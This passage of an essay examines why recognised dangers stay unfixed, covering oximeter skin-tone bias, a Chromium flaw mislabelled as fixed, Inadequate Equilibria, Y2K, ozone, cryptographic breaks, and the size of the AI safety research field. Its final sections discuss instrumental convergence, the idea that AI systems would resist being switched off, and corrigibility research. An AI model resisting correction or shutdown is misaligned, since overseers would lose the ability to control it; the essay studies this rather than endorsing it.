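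An oximeter manufacturer that recruited more dark-skinned volunteers would have paid for a larger trial and risked a worse result. Hospitals bought the devices, but the patients who wore them hadn't chosen them and couldn't feel that the readings were wrong. Even a doctor could discover the error only by taking blood from an artery, a painful procedure that the oximeter was supposed to make unnecessary.

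People also had honest doubts, since some small studies in the 1990s had found no important difference. But Jubran and Tobin's result justified a larger study, and a company with a device to sell had little reason to pay for one. The pandemic changed this, because doctors were using oximeter readings to decide which Covid patients needed treatment. The FDA issued a warning in February 2021. In January 2025 it proposed that manufacturers test at least 150 people with a measured range of skin tones. This draft recommendation came about 35 years after the first report and did not by itself change the oximeters already in hospitals.

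### A browser flaw marked as fixed

Some dangers go unrepaired because they have been wrongly recorded as fixed. In December 2022 the security researcher Lyra Rebane privately reported a flaw in Chromium, the software underlying Chrome, Edge and several other browsers. A malicious web page could keep code running in a visitor's browser after the visitor had left. An attacker could gather thousands of browsers this way and, for instance, overload a website with their traffic.

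The flaw had been found and reported, and Google's engineers agreed that it was serious. One of them commented in mid-2023 that the technical standard behind the feature would need to change, but discussion of the standard stalled, according to devtake's *Google's bug tracker auto-published exploit code for an unpatched Chromium flaw* (2026). In October 2024 a Google developer noted that the problem was still open and asked for progress.

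On 10 February 2026 someone at Google marked the flaw as fixed, then reopened it a few minutes later. Staff changed its labels so it could go through the company's reward programme, and marked it as fixed again two days later. HackingPassion's *Google Leaked the Chrome Bug That Turns Your Browser Into a Botnet* adds that Google paid Rebane $1,000, although no repair had reached any user.

The label then caused another mistake. Chromium's *Chrome Security FAQ* says that developers keep serious flaws secret until users are safe, and make the reports public "within approximately 14 weeks of the fix landing". But the tracking system counted the weeks from the label, and on 20 May it automatically made the whole report public, including working attack code. Rebane tested the attack again and it still worked, about 41 months after the original report, according to ThreatCluster's *Google Exposes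 Unfixed Chromium Flaw Allowing Remote Code Execution* (2026). Google made the report private again, but other people had already copied it.

Anyone who saw the open report and knew the policy would have had good reason to believe the flaw was gone. A manager who judged the security team by how many problems it had closed would have had the same reason. The reward programme sensibly pays people for reporting flaws, but Google could pay the reward and close the case without anyone trying the attack again. Running Rebane's demonstration once in February would have exposed the mistake.

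HackingPassion reports that the repair arrived in Chrome 149, which Google's *Chrome 149* (2026) dates to 2 June, 13 days after the accidental publication. Embarrassment may have helped prompt the repair. Google could perhaps have made it at any time, since it apparently just blocks the kind of background download that the attack relied on. But the work could already have been under way, and there were reasons to put other flaws first. The attacker's code stayed inside the browser and couldn't read the user's files, and by late May nobody had publicly reported an attack that used it.

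### Efficiency, inexploitability and adequacy

The economist in the joke won't pick up the $20 bill because he assumes that someone would already have taken a real one. His reasoning depends on the finder getting to keep the money, whereas an engineer who repairs a weld doesn't receive the value of the lives she saves. *Inadequate Equilibria* separates three ideas that help to show when the economist's reasoning applies.

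A price is efficient relative to a person if that person can't predict which way it will move on average. Share prices are efficient relative to nearly everyone, because if a company's shares were obviously underpriced, traders would buy them until the price rose to correct this.

Overpricing is harder to correct in houses than in shares. Yudkowsky imagines a town with 10,000 houses for sale and 20,000 buyers convinced that prices can only rise. Professional investors can see that the local oil business may collapse. With shares, they could borrow some, sell them and buy them back more cheaply later, which would push the price down. Nobody can do that with a particular house, so prices stay too high even though well-informed people know it. Yudkowsky calls such a market inexploitable because nobody can profit from its mistakes. A house that was obviously too cheap would still sell quickly,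 so the theory predicts that houses can stay overpriced but not underpriced.

Adequacy is like market efficiency, but for doing good rather than making a profit. In Yudkowsky's terms, part of society is adequate at saving 10,000 lives for $100,000 if people there have already taken every obvious opportunity to save lives at that cost or less. Someone who says that experts must have fixed a danger by now is assuming adequacy, usually because they have learned from markets to expect efficiency.

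His simplest model of inadequacy includes only researchers and funders. Researchers will take on any project that promises enough citations for the work, and funders will pay for any project that promises enough prestige. A project that would save many lives but bring neither citations nor prestige doesn't happen. One selfless researcher can't fix this alone, because the funders won't pay for her project unless it brings them prestige. A researcher and a funder would both have to change at once. If the funders cared only about saving lives, one selfless researcher would be enough, since she could get funding for the best neglected project.

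Yudkowsky sorts the causes of inadequacy into three groups. In the first, the people who decide gain little from deciding well, as with the oximeters. In the second, someone knows something but can't prove it to the person who decides. A used-car dealer with a good car has this problem because dealers with bad cars make the same promises. So does an honest welder whose letter arrives with forty letters from cranks.

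He considers the remaining cause the most important. It is a bad Nash equilibrium, where nobody can do better by changing course alone. Suppose a new classified ads site is better than the one everybody uses. The first seller to move finds no buyers, and the first buyer finds nothing for sale, so everyone stays on the old site, though they would all be happier if they moved together.

The book's main example combines all of these. Some babies can't digest food, so hospitals feed them through a vein. For decades the fat in the American mixture came entirely from soybean oil, and many of the babies developed liver damage. Yudkowsky cites a trial in which doctors gave fish oil to 42 babies whose livers were already damaged. Three died and one needed a transplant. Among 49 babies who had soybean oil, 12 died and six needed transplants. The difference is large, though it may exaggerate the benefit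 because doctors hadn't assigned the babies at random. As late as 2012 only one hospital in the United States could provide the better mixture, and nobody could legally sell it across state lines.

The problem went unrepaired even though nobody involved wanted babies to die. Scientists who ran a bigger trial to confirm the result would have earned little credit, because journals prefer new discoveries. Most people who heard the explanation couldn't judge it or pass it on, because it involves the chemistry of fats. Parents usually learned about the problem only when their own baby was ill. The FDA approved a fish oil product for these babies in 2018, the year after the book came out.

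### Does "the system is broken" explain too much?

Someone who knows these ideas can use them to explain almost any inaction, even when doing nothing was wise. Ben Kuhn, a software engineer, collected cases in which people had blamed the foolishness of civilisation and overlooked an ordinary reason.

One example is Yudkowsky's own suggestion that cities could have had self-driving cars years earlier by putting them in tunnels, where there are no pedestrians or deer. In his account, the tunnels needed electric cars, the electric cars needed automatic driving and the automatic driving needed tunnels, so none of them could come first. Kuhn points out that tunnels tend to cost $100 million or more per mile, which is enough to explain why cities didn't build them. Yudkowsky also described a city in which cables would lift whole houses and carry them to new sites. One engineering objection is that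 houses would fall on other houses whenever part of the system failed.

The investor Peter Thiel made a similar mistake about Solyndra, a solar power company that went bankrupt after receiving large sums of public money. Its panels were cylinders, which have π times the surface of flat panels of the same width. Thiel concluded that they were less than a third as efficient, and said the government had failed to do the school geometry. His comparison holds only when the sun is directly overhead. A cylinder catches as much light from a low sun as from a high one, and the panels didn't need motors to turn them, so more fitted on a roof. Kuhn thinks the company failed mainly because ordinary panels became much cheaper. The officials may still have made a bad investment, but not for the reason Thiel gave.

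He also mentions organ donation, where people often cite the failure to presume consent as proof of incompetence. An expert he quotes expects presumed consent to produce few extra organs, and worries that grieving families who felt overruled would turn the public against donation.

Kuhn admits that most of his examples aren't decisive individually. They also concern bold schemes more than the repair of known dangers, and it is easier to justify not building a flying house than not mending a weld. But repairs can have hidden drawbacks too. A hospital in 1991 could have aimed for higher oximeter readings in all its Black patients, as the 1990 study implied. It might reasonably have hesitated, because race is a crude guide to skin colour and too much oxygen can also do harm. Those reasons didn't excuse a manufacturer from testing its device on more than two people with dark skin.

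Yudkowsky warns against sloppy cynicism. In a long dialogue in his book, a visitor from a better world asks why nobody has saved the babies. A student called Simplicio keeps answering that people are cowards and sheep, or that scientists are pawns of the medical industry. An economist keeps correcting him and explains how decent people could produce the same result. A useful explanation like hers has to name the people who could act and what they would lose by acting, so that it can be tested. For example, if lead stayed in petrol because powerful companies profited from it, removing it should have become easier when one of them stopped profiting, and it did.

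In *Review of “Inadequate Equilibria,” by Eliezer Yudkowsky*, the computer scientist Aaronson agrees with Yudkowsky that a blogger could be right about a central bank's bad policy, because insiders who knew it was bad might be unable to change it. He also agrees that the same blogger is very unlikely to have noticed that IBM's shares are mispriced.

His main objection is that bad equilibria may be less common than the book suggests. In about two-thirds of his own struggles with bureaucracies, he reached one person who could have solved the problem without making anyone worse off and chose not to. This evidence is one man's memory of infuriating experiences, and he may have mistaken officials who would be punished for bending a rule for officials who didn't care. One reader commented under the review that the book is mostly about how societies come to know things, and that obstructive bureaucracies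 are a separate issue.

The disagreement matters to anyone who wants a repair made. If one supervisor is sitting on the report about the bridge, the inspector can go to the supervisor's boss or to a newspaper, and persuading either one may be enough. But if the county can't close the bridge until the state pays for a diversion, and the state won't pay until the county has set a date, replacing the supervisor won't help. The inspector would have to get the county and the state to commit at the same meeting.

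## When has expert attention found and fixed a danger?

Everyone knew the date when the year-2000 bug would take effect, so fixing it was harder to postpone than the bridge repair, which the county could keep moving to next year's budget because nobody knew when the weld would fail.

### The year-2000 bug

Many early programs stored years as two digits, because computer memory was expensive. In 2000 such a program would read "00" as 1900, and might calculate that a woman born in 1960 was minus 60 years old. The American programmer Bob Bemer warned about this in print in 1971, but for two decades hardly anyone acted. Managers expected to replace the software long before the problem mattered, but they kept using it.

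The US Social Security Administration began work on the year 2000 problem in 1989, after one of its programs failed on dates beyond 1999. Most organisations started much later. By 1998 it was clear who was responsible for the repairs. President Clinton put a former budget official, John Koskinen, in charge of the federal effort, and Congressman Stephen Horn published school-style grades for each department. Regulators made listed companies tell shareholders how ready they were. A new law gave companies some protection from lawsuits over what they disclosed about their repairs, so they had less reason to keep faults secret.

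Anyone could test a system for the year 2000 bug by setting its clock forward. When Chrysler tried this at an assembly plant, the security system shut down and nobody could get in or out. In the spring of 1999, about 400 Wall Street firms rehearsed several days of trading around a simulated New Year. The US Commerce Department estimated that the country spent about $100 billion on the bug, including about $8.5 billion by the federal government.

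Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000. A US Senate committee concluded that the work to fix the Y2K bug had averted a crisis. The Australian economist John Quiggin argued in 2005 that much of the money spent on it had been wasted, and that many organisations could have waited to see what broke and then fixed it.

Sceptics point out that Italy, Russia and South Korea started their Y2K repairs late and spent far less, yet had no more serious trouble than the United States. Similarly, only 28 percent of American schools had their most important systems ready by September 1999, and few had problems in January 2000.

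These comparisons are weaker than they look, because a repair to shared software protects everyone who installs it. A bank in Milan ran on operating systems and databases that American suppliers had already corrected. Countries that started late also tended to depend less on computers, and they could copy methods others had paid to develop. The comparisons are fair evidence that the last few billion dollars spent on repairs achieved little, but they can't show what would have happened if nobody had repaired anything.

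Better evidence about the danger comes from systems that still had the bug when they had to process a date in 2000. In 1997 a Michigan grocer sued the supplier of its cash registers, which crashed when customers paid with cards that expired in 2000. In the last days of 1999, about 10,000 HSBC card machines in British shops stopped working because they checked dates a few days ahead. So the bug could stop a business from trading, though Quiggin may still be right that many organisations overpaid to remove it.

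People noticed within minutes when a card machine stopped working, but staff didn't discover a fault in a Sheffield hospital computer until late May 2000, because its results looked normal. The computer got the ages of pregnant women wrong, and so gave 154 of them an incorrect estimate of their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome.

Some Y2K repairs were also temporary. A quick method called windowing let programs keep two-digit years by treating 00 to 20, for example, as 2000 to 2020. In January 2020 *New Scientist* linked several new failures to windowing, including New York parking meters that refused cards.

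### The ozone layer

The ozone layer absorbs ultraviolet light that can cause skin cancer. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland predicted that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, would damage it. CFCs are so stable that they drift into the upper atmosphere intact. There, ultraviolet light breaks them up and frees chlorine, which destroys ozone in two steps:

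Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom comes out unchanged, so it can do this many thousands of times.

The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, before anyone had measured a loss of ozone. The National Research Council's estimate of the eventual loss then fell from about 16 percent in 1979 to between 2 and 4 percent in 1984. In 1985, Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that the ozone above their Halley station each October had thinned by about a third. Nobody had predicted this, because the models left out reactions that take place on the surfaces of polar clouds and release chlorine in a form that destroys ozone very quickly.

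A NASA satellite had been measuring ozone over Antarctica since 1978. Pawan Bhartia and Richard McPeters, who worked on the data, say their software marked any reading below 180 Dobson units as suspect but kept it. (One hundred Dobson units correspond to a layer of pure ozone a millimetre deep.) This contradicts the popular story that NASA's computers threw away the low readings as errors. In 1984 they noticed a large cluster of marked readings over Antarctica from the previous October. They compared these with readings from a ground instrument at the South Pole, which showed about 300 units. The satellite therefore seemed to be at fault, but the ground readings were wrong. By the time the NASA team presented its results at a conference in August 1985, the British paper had been out for three months.

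A Japanese scientist, Shigeru Chubachi, had shown low ozone readings from another Antarctic station at a meeting in Greece in 1984, but few people took notice. Farman had hesitated for years to publish his own. His instrument was old, and according to several histories of the discovery, he also doubted his readings, which were correct, because NASA had a satellite and far more staff and had reported nothing.

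Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, a treaty to cut CFC production, on 16 September 1987, while research aircraft were still collecting the measurements that settled what was causing the ozone hole. No country wanted to give up CFCs while its competitors went on selling them. The treaty dealt with this by having many countries commit at once and by restricting trade with those that stayed out. A later amendment added a fund to help poorer countries comply.

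DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, had promised in the 1970s to stop making them if reputable evidence showed that they were harmful. The maker of leaded petrol had made a similar offer. But public agencies paid for most of the ozone research, so researchers found the evidence, and in 1988 DuPont announced that it would stop. It also hoped to sell the substitutes, which must have made the promise easier to keep.

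The treaty's Ozone Secretariat reports that countries have now phased out 99.5 percent of ozone-depleting substances. If current policies continue, the ozone layer should return to its 1980 state by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. These dates come from the official 2022 assessment, which the World Meteorological Organization summarises in *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. The full text of the next assessment, *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026), is due at the end of the year.

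The size of the ozone hole in a single year is a poor guide to whether the ozone layer is recovering. The 2025 hole was the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992, according to WMO (2026). The 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring, which NOAA (2026), the US oceans and atmosphere agency, attributes to unusual winds around the Antarctic. A NASA scientist quoted in NOAA's announcement estimates that the 2026 hole would have been one to two million square miles larger if the air still held as much of the ozone-damaging chemicals as it did in 2000.

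The treaty also has a gap because it exempts ozone-depleting chemicals used as feedstock, the raw material for other products. Its designers assumed that only 0.5 percent of these chemicals would escape and that their use would decline. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) found both assumptions wrong. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports that use rose by 163 percent between 2000 and 2024 and that about 3.6 percent now escapes. Together these figures imply that emissions are about 19 times what a 0.5 percent leak would have released in 2000. Reimann and colleagues estimate that these emissions could delay the ozone layer's recovery in the middle latitudes by about seven years.

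Researchers can find such gaps because they keep measuring the air. In 2018 they noticed that one banned gas, CFC-11, was declining too slowly, and they later traced much of the excess to eastern China. Emissions then fell again. The International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026) credits continuous monitoring with helping governments judge the treaty and adjust it repeatedly. WMO now warns that the ability to track long-term recovery is disappearing, according to Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026). In November 2026 the treaty's members discussed new monitoring stations, mainly for the global South, but couldn't agree on how to run them.

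### Paying people to break the code

Cryptographers have a formal way to invite attacks on a design before anyone relies on it. A large quantum computer could break most of the methods that now protect internet traffic, so in 2016 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked for replacements. It accepted 69 candidates and required each team to publish its full design. Other researchers, including the rival teams, tried to break the designs over several rounds.

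Rainbow, a digital signature method from 2005, reached the final group. Its public key is a large set of quadratic equations in many unknowns. Forging a signature means solving these equations, which is very hard, but the owner of the secret key knows a hidden layered structure that makes them easy to solve. In February 2022 Ward Beullens, a researcher at IBM, showed that an attacker could uncover this structure by solving a much smaller set of equations. For one version at the lowest security level, he recovered the secret key in an average of 53 hours on a laptop.

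SIKE, a method for agreeing on a secret key, failed that summer. It grew out of a 2011 design in which the secret is a route of many small steps between two elliptic curves. The route's start and end could be public because finding the route itself seemed infeasible. But the method also required each user to publish where the route sends certain points on the first curve.

Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru, of KU Leuven in Belgium, used those extra points in their attack. The attacker guesses the first small step of the route and then combines two curves into a more complicated surface. If the guess is right, further calculations split that surface back into two curves, which almost never happens when the guess is wrong. The attacker can therefore check each step before going on to the next, instead of having to guess the whole route at once. Recovering a key for the smallest version of SIKE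 took about an hour on a single processor core.

The central theorem behind the attack on SIKE dates from 1997. David Jao, one of SIKE's inventors, said afterwards that somebody could have noticed the attack at any time. Microsoft had offered up to $50,000 for breaking reduced versions of SIKE, which gave people a reason to look. But few cryptographers knew this area of geometry, so more reviewers with the same training might not have helped much.

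Both failures count in favour of the process, because NIST had not made either method a standard and had other candidates to choose from. Google and Cloudflare had tried SIKE on some real internet traffic, but they combined it with a conventional method, so an attacker would have had to break both. By contrast, the flaw in the EDK II firmware was discovered after manufacturers had been building the code into their products for years.

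The same failures are a reason not to trust a method just because it has survived. Rainbow lasted 17 years before it was broken, and the design behind SIKE lasted 11, with skilled people trying to break them for part of that time. Such failures were not rare. By the cryptographer Daniel Bernstein's 2023 count, about a quarter of the candidates that nobody had broken in the first round were later found to fall short of the competition's minimum security level.

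The same thing happened in 2026 to HAWK, a signature method in a later NIST competition. HAWK had passed two rounds of expert review over two years when Claude Mythos Preview found an attack that significantly weakens it, as Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* explains. No system in use depended on HAWK.

NIST doesn't assume that the winners are safe either. In 2022 it chose Kyber, a method for agreeing on keys, and in 2025 it picked HQC as a backup. HQC rests on different mathematics, so a single discovery is less likely to break both.

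### The numbers nobody could explain

Sometimes a suspected danger turns out not to exist. In 2000 NIST adopted a set of elliptic curves for digital signatures, and computers around the world now use them. An elliptic curve has an equation of the form y² = x³ + ax + b. For these curves, the standard derives b by putting a starting number, or seed, through a hash function, which scrambles it irreversibly. The National Security Agency (NSA) supplied the seeds and didn't explain where they came from.

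Hashing prevented the NSA from choosing a convenient b and working backwards to a seed. But the agency could have tried one seed after another until it found a curve with a weakness that only it knew about. This suspicion was reasonable because the NSA did put a backdoor in another standard, the random number generator Dual_EC_DRBG (Cook, 2026, *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves*). In *Failures in NIST's ECC standards*, Bernstein and Lange (2016) cite news reports from 2013 that the agency spent $250 million a year on a programme to make systems exploitable, partly by influencing standards.

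Most specialists trusted the curves anyway. In 2015 Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes argued that the NSA was unlikely to have known in 1997 of a weakness that outside researchers still hadn't found after more than 15 years of work. This is one of the better versions of the argument from expert attention, since many able people had been trying to break elliptic curves and would have become famous if they had succeeded. But it couldn't rule out a rare weakness of a kind that nobody outside the agency had thought of. Bernstein and Tanja Lange later described how the NSA could have looked for a curve with such a weakness if it had been free to choose among about 2^70 seeds.

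According to the best available story, an NSA mathematician named Jerry Solinas made the seeds by hashing a joke, something like a request that he and his colleague Bob get a raise. He had forgotten the exact words, and he died in 2023. That year, Valsorda's *Announcing the $12k NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty* offered $12,288 to anyone who could find the words, or triple that if the winner gave the money to charity.

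Because of the story, people had looked for English sentences, but there were none. In October 2026, researchers at Anthropic announced that they had found the real origin with help from the company's model Claude. Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) sums up the answer as "It's just timestamps". Somebody had started an ordinary random number generator from a computer's clock and tried its output until a number gave a valid curve. The seed for P-256 comes from a clock reading in the early hours of 16 August 1997, Greenwich time.

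In *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, Valsorda (2026) wrote his own version of the procedure and got the same seeds. About half of the valid seeds it produces are missing from the standard, and nobody knows why. To allow for this, he supposed that the NSA could have picked any second in 1997 or 1998 and any of the first 16 suitable curves. That gives about a billion choices, roughly a trillion times too few for the technique that Bernstein and Lange described.

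This is better evidence than 25 years without a successful attack, because it limits what the NSA could have done and doesn't depend on what outsiders failed to notice. It also shows that the specialists were right to trust the curves.

### What the cases share

| Case | Named responsibility | Deadline | Visible failure | Reward for finding faults | Ability to test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year-2000 bug | Officials and company directors | 1 January 2000 | Usually | Paid repair work, avoided losses | Set the clock forward |
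| Ozone layer | Governments in the treaty | Phase-out dates | From 1985 | Scientific credit, sales of substitutes | Measure the air |
| Encryption competition | NIST and each design team | End of each round | A published attack | Prestige, some prizes | Anyone may attack |
| Curve seeds | Nobody, for explaining them | None | None | Bounty | Recompute the seeds |

In every row, somebody stood to gain by finding the fault or the answer, and other people could check the result without trusting whoever announced it. Three of the cases also had named responsibility and a deadline. The seeds had neither, and their origin stayed unknown for 26 years, though there was less urgency because nothing had gone wrong. Failure was visible in the same three cases, but it became visible late for ozone and, in Sheffield, only months after the harm.

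Several of these features were missing when dangers went unfixed. Nobody had a deadline for testing pulse oximeters on more people with dark skin, and the manufacturers stood to lose by finding a fault.

Four cases can't prove that these five features caused the successes. Five features, each present or absent, can combine in 32 ways, and four cases cover at most four of those combinations. The features also tend to occur together, since it is easier to set a deadline for a danger that people can measure. Self-interest may have mattered more than any of the features. The year-2000 bug threatened the organisations that had to pay for the repair, and the makers of CFCs had substitutes to sell.

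A danger can also have most of these features and still remain. Engineers had tested welded steel joints for thirty years before the Northridge earthquake exposed their weakness. NIST was the named body responsible for the random number generator Dual_EC_DRBG. In 2007 two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, showed publicly how whoever had chosen the generator's constants could predict its output, and other specialists could check their reasoning at once. NIST withdrew the generator only in 2014, after the press had reported on the NSA's programme. The lack of a deadline or a visible failure may explain the delay, but the NSA, which had helped to write the standard, also wanted the flaw to stay.

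## How much expert attention do AI safety problems receive?

Most AI researchers try to make models more capable or cheaper to run. A minority work on safety, and they are spread over many problems, so one problem may have hundreds of people working on it while another has almost none. The total number of AI researchers is therefore a poor guide to how many are working on a particular safety problem. Similarly, if a county employs 500 engineers, but most of them plan roads, 20 inspect bridges and one knows how to scan a weld, then only that one is likely to find a cracked weld in a bridge.

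### What AI researchers know about safety research

People who build AI don't necessarily know what safety researchers worry about. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 AI experts, about two-thirds of them academics, how well they knew several concepts. Sixty-three percent had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. This is the idea that AI systems with very different goals will tend to pursue some of the same subgoals. For instance, a system that has to fetch coffee and one that has to cure a disease both have a reason to avoid being switched off, since neither could then finish its task. Fifty-eight percent had never heard of, or knew only the name of, scalable oversight, which means ways for people to check and control systems more capable than themselves.

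According to the paper's abstract, only 21 percent of respondents had heard of instrumental convergence, but that doesn't match the paper's table. In the table, 63 percent knew at most the name, so the other 37 percent knew at least a little about the idea. The 21 percent are those who said they knew it well or knew a fair amount about it.

Someone can also know an idea without knowing what safety researchers call it. Field also asked about empirical risk minimisation, which means choosing the model that makes the smallest errors on its training data. Most people who train models do some version of this, yet 43 percent of respondents knew at most the name. Similarly, 51 percent agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AI, which is close to the instrumental convergence thesis, but only 37 percent knew that term. Some respondents therefore probably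 held the view without having read the literature on it.

The least concerned respondents tended to be the least familiar with the terms. Among people who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, 15 percent agreed that we can always just turn off AIs that behave badly, compared with 41 percent of the others. Field suggests that scepticism about AI risk may come more from unfamiliarity than from disagreement. That may be true, but people who already worry about AI also have more reason to read about it.

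The evidence for Field's explanation is thin. The correlation between knowing the term "instrumental convergence" and thinking that people overstate catastrophic risks was −0.23, so knowing the term accounts for only about 5 percent of the variation in that opinion. Part of the correlation may come from the roughly ten safety researchers in the sample, who knew the terms and were much more worried than everyone else. Field also gave respondents a short passage to read, in most cases a warning about AI or other technologies, and their opinions hardly changed. However, a few minutes' reading is a weak test, and some respondents may have seen the arguments before.

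Field emailed 1,090 people, and only about 10 percent replied. Those interested in safety may have been more likely to reply. Of those who replied, 37 percent knew something about instrumental convergence. If only 20 percent of the others did, the figure for the whole group would be about 22 percent.

So it is risky to assume that a typical machine learning researcher would have noticed if, say, AI systems were likely to resist being shut down. Many researchers take the general danger seriously, but a researcher can do so and still spend all their working time on something else, such as making models faster. In Field's survey, 77 percent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the researchers in a newer survey favour slowing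 or stopping frontier AI development.

### Counting safety researchers

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that about 600 people work on technical AI safety and another 500 on non-technical safety. The same author's estimates for 2022 were 300 and 100. These are full-time equivalents, so two people who each spend half their time on safety count as one. The count can easily miss people at large companies who work on safety only occasionally.

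The total depends heavily on what counts as safety research. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* estimates that more than 500 people work on iterative alignment alone, which means nudging a model towards better behaviour by training it on its own output. This is a large part of what developers do in post-training. If this estimate and the one for the whole technical field used the same definition of safety research, nearly everyone in the field would be working on this one approach. More likely, the definitions differ. The same training can teach a model to refuse to help with a bomb and to be polite to customers, so the engineers who do it could count as safety researchers or as product developers. Depending on that choice, the technical field has several hundred people or perhaps more than a thousand.

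Arb Research estimates that safety teams make up less than 5 percent of staff at each of five large developers (OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, xAI and Meta), and less than 1 percent at one of them. Comparing safety teams with total staff is a little unfair to the companies, because the total includes salespeople and lawyers, who don't work on making models more capable. Counting only safety teams also misses safety work that a company has merged into its other research, as Meta says it has done.

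One measure of the attention safety gets is its share of research compute, the processing power that researchers use. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that developers report how they divide this compute. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports the company's own estimate of 6% for the week of 13 to 20 July. The estimate covers only one week at one company, and Anthropic decided what to count as safety. It may also understate how much thought safety gets, because reading thousands of a model's answers for signs of deception takes far less computing than training a new model.

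It is hard to say whether any of these numbers is large enough. Ward Beullens broke the Rainbow signature method alone after it had survived 17 years, so a few people can be enough if they have the right training and choose the right problem.

### Where the work goes

Arb Research's companion website, also called *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025*, sorts research agendas by the problem they address. It lists 24 agendas for the difficulty of specifying human values but only six for corrigibility, an AI system's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down. If instrumental convergence is right, corrigibility is hard to achieve because a system with almost any goal has a reason to resist correction or shutdown. An agenda may involve three researchers or three hundred, so these counts are only a rough guide to effort. Arb Research estimates that between 10 and 50 people work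 on unlearning, the attempt to remove dangerous knowledge from a trained model.

The *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* also counts 34 papers on measuring general capabilities, 13 on testing whether models can act on their own for long periods, and six on testing whether they know how to make chemical or biological weapons. The last figure probably understates the work being done, perhaps by a lot, because developers test for weapons knowledge before release and have good reasons not to publish the details. Outsiders can't tell how thorough this private testing is.

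Arb Research says its reviewers are not specialists in most of the topics, spent about two hours on each entry and used only public information. They left out whole areas, including policy and the deliberate misuse of AI, so a topic's absence from the review doesn't show that people have neglected it. They also say they mostly captured "legible work on legible problems", meaning problems that someone can already write a paper about. A danger that nobody has yet described clearly would not appear in the review, even as an entry with no researchers.

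Other reviews focus on work that remains to be done. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) covers each stage of risk management, from planning to mitigation, and identifies who is best placed to solve each open problem. This is useful because when many people could solve a problem, each can leave it to somebody else, which is known as the volunteer's dilemma. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), an international statement, includes ways to assess the risk of losing control of AI. This shows that the contributors think somebody should do this work, but it is little evidence of how many people are doing it.

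### What companies have reason to fix

Developers have a commercial reason to fix faults that drive customers away. A lawyer who finds an invented court case in a chatbot's answer may cancel her subscription, so the company gains by reducing hallucinations. Arb Research lists "most of the industry" as the funder of iterative alignment, which improves behaviour that customers see.

A developer also has a reason to fix a fault that is delaying a product. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the company's first model to reach its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools, the model could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's rules require stronger safeguards for such a model, so anyone at the company who wanted to sell Astra needed safeguards that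 would at least satisfy the people applying the rules.

Companies have less commercial reason to fix a fault when customers like it, as many do with sycophancy, or when it would do serious harm only in a later, more capable model. Corrigibility is mostly a problem of the second kind, since a customer who dislikes what a chatbot is doing can usually close the window. An engineer who trains away a visible symptom may also satisfy customers even if the cause remains. The weaker commercial incentive might help explain why corrigibility has so few research agendas, though researchers may also avoid it because they don't know how to make progress on it.

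Safety research also takes computing power that a company could use to serve customers or build its next model. Gan (2026) models this trade-off in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*. If development at full speed would have a 75 percent chance of ending in catastrophe, moving compute from customers to safety research early on cuts that chance to 51 percent in Gan's baseline case. The exact numbers deserve little trust because they depend on assumptions about how quickly safety research reduces the danger, but the model makes the trade-off clear. Mills (2026) reports in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* that industry insiders told Axios the race between companies and countries may be impossible to reconcile with safety.

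Companies pay for some research with no obvious customer. For years, Anthropic's interpretability team mainly tried to understand completely how neural networks produce their behaviour. According to Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), the team now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had already moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, 2025). These changes may not be commercially motivated, since Lindsey's main reason is that models are misbehaving now and people need to understand why. Still, two leading teams have reduced their work on the same long-term problem, and someone who remembers their earlier papers could easily assume the work is continuing as before.

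### Who is able to look

Anyone with an account can test a released model, but outsiders need a company's permission to find out how it trains and monitors its models. In the autumn of 2026, two developers began allowing outsiders to learn more about this.

A review by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, shows that outside readers can catch weaknesses in a company's safety evidence. In February 2026, Anthropic reported a very low risk that its models would cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR (2026) agreed with this conclusion but found the evidence for it inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model, which METR thought had too few respondents and overly coarse questions. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". METR said it would probably have rejected the conclusion on Anthropic's evidence alone,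 but later evidence, including METR's own tests, supported it.

In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team. Six METR employees now have equipment and workspace at the company and can use its internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto their conclusions, as Boero (2026) notes in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, but it can require them to remove some sensitive information.

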